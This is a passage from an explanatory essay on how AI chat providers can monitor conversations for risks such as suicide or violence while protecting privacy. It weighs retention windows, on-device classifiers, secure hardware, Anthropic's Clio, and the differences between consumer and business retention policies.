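That gives 50% for a week, 75% for two weeks and 95% for 30 days. Going from 30 days to 90 would triple the amount of stored text and add at most five percentage points. The ten-day average is invented, but a provider could measure the real one and choose its window to match. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for a meaningful period but does not argue that the period has to be 30 days.

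How much a short window weakens monitoring depends on the risk. Someone planning a crime can wait until the window has passed, which is a reason not to publish its length. Anthropic hasn't published the length of the rolling window in its new system. A person in despair is unlikely to time messages that way, so secrecy is harder to justify for a suicide monitor, and users would benefit from knowing how long their messages are stored. Shorter storage can also limit abuse by people with legitimate access. The Next Web reports that Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention period to seven days in August after dozens of cases of police abuse.

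**Expiring notes** keep a few sentences and let the provider delete the chat they came from, as it could with OpenAI's safety summaries. But the notes concentrate the most sensitive material. A thief who stole them would get a list of people the monitor had flagged, without having to search through a much larger collection of mostly ordinary chats. Deleting the chat also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Robin's note records an interest in school attacks and the chat is gone, a reviewer can't see that it was about a history essay. Letting Robin read and dispute the note while the chat still exists would help.

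**A classifier on the user's device** can warn the user without telling the company. Apple's Communication Safety, for example, runs on children's iPhones, where it detects and blurs nude photos without telling Apple. In 2021 Apple also proposed checking photos on the phone against a list of known abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud, but this system would have reported users with enough matches. Security researchers objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and Apple dropped the plan the next year.

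This design has another limit for a chatbot in the cloud, because the provider has to receive Robin's words to answer them. The history could still stay on the phone, where a small classifier could compare the question about Fridays with the older chat and show Robin a crisis line. That classifier would be less accurate, since a phone can't run the largest models, and people could study their copy of it to learn how to avoid it. The phone could also remove names before it sends anything. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download to find and mask personal details in text. But Zaman and Garimella's experiment on anonymized chat histories showed how much a model can infer from the text that remains.

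**Secure hardware** is meant to keep the provider's staff from reading what its servers process. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses, so an administrator who controls the machine can't look inside. Before sending any text, the customer's software asks the processor to prove which program it is running, a check called remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's software sends the text only if the fingerprint matches a version that the customer or an independent expert has inspected. This could keep staff from changing the monitor unnoticed, because a changed program would have a different fingerprint.

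OpenAI is already testing such hardware for the model's answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that on November 25 the company began a pilot of Private Inference, the other part of its Private Intelligence package, with a small group of business customers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads the relevant team at OpenAI, argues that these methods can allow strong safety checks without routine human access, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

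Providers change their classifiers often, and someone has to approve the new fingerprint each change produces. If customers approve automatically, the check loses most of its value. Appeals are difficult because nobody at the company can see the classifier's input. The hardware is also vulnerable. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from widely used Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. Even perfect attestation proves only which program ran, so running a badly trained monitor in a sealed server wouldn't reduce its mistakes.

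Analysts can use summaries of many conversations to learn what people ask for without opening individual chats. Anthropic described its system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users or conversations. The model writes a title and description for each remaining group and checks the descriptions for private information before analysts see them. An analyst might learn, for example, that many people ask for help with job interviews.

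Clio also identified a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because the overall pattern broke the rules, even though no single conversation did. Clio also showed that a classifier was wrongly flagging harmless material such as role-playing games. An evaluator could use the same method to find which subjects a suicide monitor misjudges, while reading far less of users' private chats.

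Clio can't replace the monitor, though. It discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy, since rare conversations are the easiest to trace to a person. A conversation like Robin's is rare, so Clio would most likely discard it or merge it into a large group about bullying at school. Clio also has to process the original conversations, which the provider still stores under its ordinary rules.

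### Business customers and everyone else

Neither of the new business systems covers personal ChatGPT or Claude accounts. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's zero retention controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and The Next Web adds that they never did. Anthropic's June rule left its consumer plans unchanged because the company already stored those conversations.

A consumer's chat normally stays stored until the user deletes it, so it may be kept indefinitely. Once the user deletes it, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. If the user has allowed training, the company may keep the chat in de-identified form for up to five years. OpenAI also generally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but makes exceptions for security and legal duties.

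Providers can keep flagged conversations much longer. Anthropic's consumer policy in 2025 let it keep a chat for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged it as a violation. Anthropic may also keep safety scores for seven years, so a false positive could leave Robin with a risk score long after Robin leaves school. Google may keep human-reviewed chats for three years. OpenAI's security exception has no comparable public limit. The 30-day rule that upset Anthropic's business customers would be an improvement for many consumers, because the 30 days start when someone sends a message, not when they delete it.

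In May 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts, including chats users had chosen to delete, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or zero-retention customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court later ordered it to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case.

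Providers have some good reasons for treating consumers and businesses differently. Consumers want to reopen old chats, which requires storage. A business has a contract and a known address, while a personal account may belong to anyone, so the provider knows less about who is using it when it suspects misuse. Banks and hospitals also have legal duties that force them to ask for strict terms, and enough money to make it worthwhile for providers to agree. But these reasons have little to do with how private the conversations are. Both groups may share sensitive information, such as trade secrets in a bank's software queries or the only record of someone's suicidal thoughts in a personal account.

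Copying the business systems wouldn't solve this, because they depend on a security team separate from the person under suspicion, and consumers have no such team. An alert sent only to a suicidal user amounts to a crisis line message, which may be enough in many cases, but one sent only to someone planning a murder warns them that they have been noticed.

A provider could still use this kind of storage. It could encrypt consumers' chats, run the monitor in secure hardware, show crisis messages automatically, and let reviewers open a conversation only after a serious flag. In the earlier example of a million users, the two-stage monitor flagged about 6,200 people a week, so staff would be unable to open the chats of the other 99%. That would be much better than a system in which only company rules stop employees from reading chats.

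However, the user couldn't hold the only key, because the provider can't report a threat of violence unless it can open the conversation against the user's wishes. A court could order the provider to use that ability for other purposes. Encryption also wouldn't protect people flagged by mistake if every flag were enough to open a chat. About 5,000 of the 6,200 flags in the example were wrong, and reviewers would see those conversations unless flagging became more accurate or the threshold for human review were raised.
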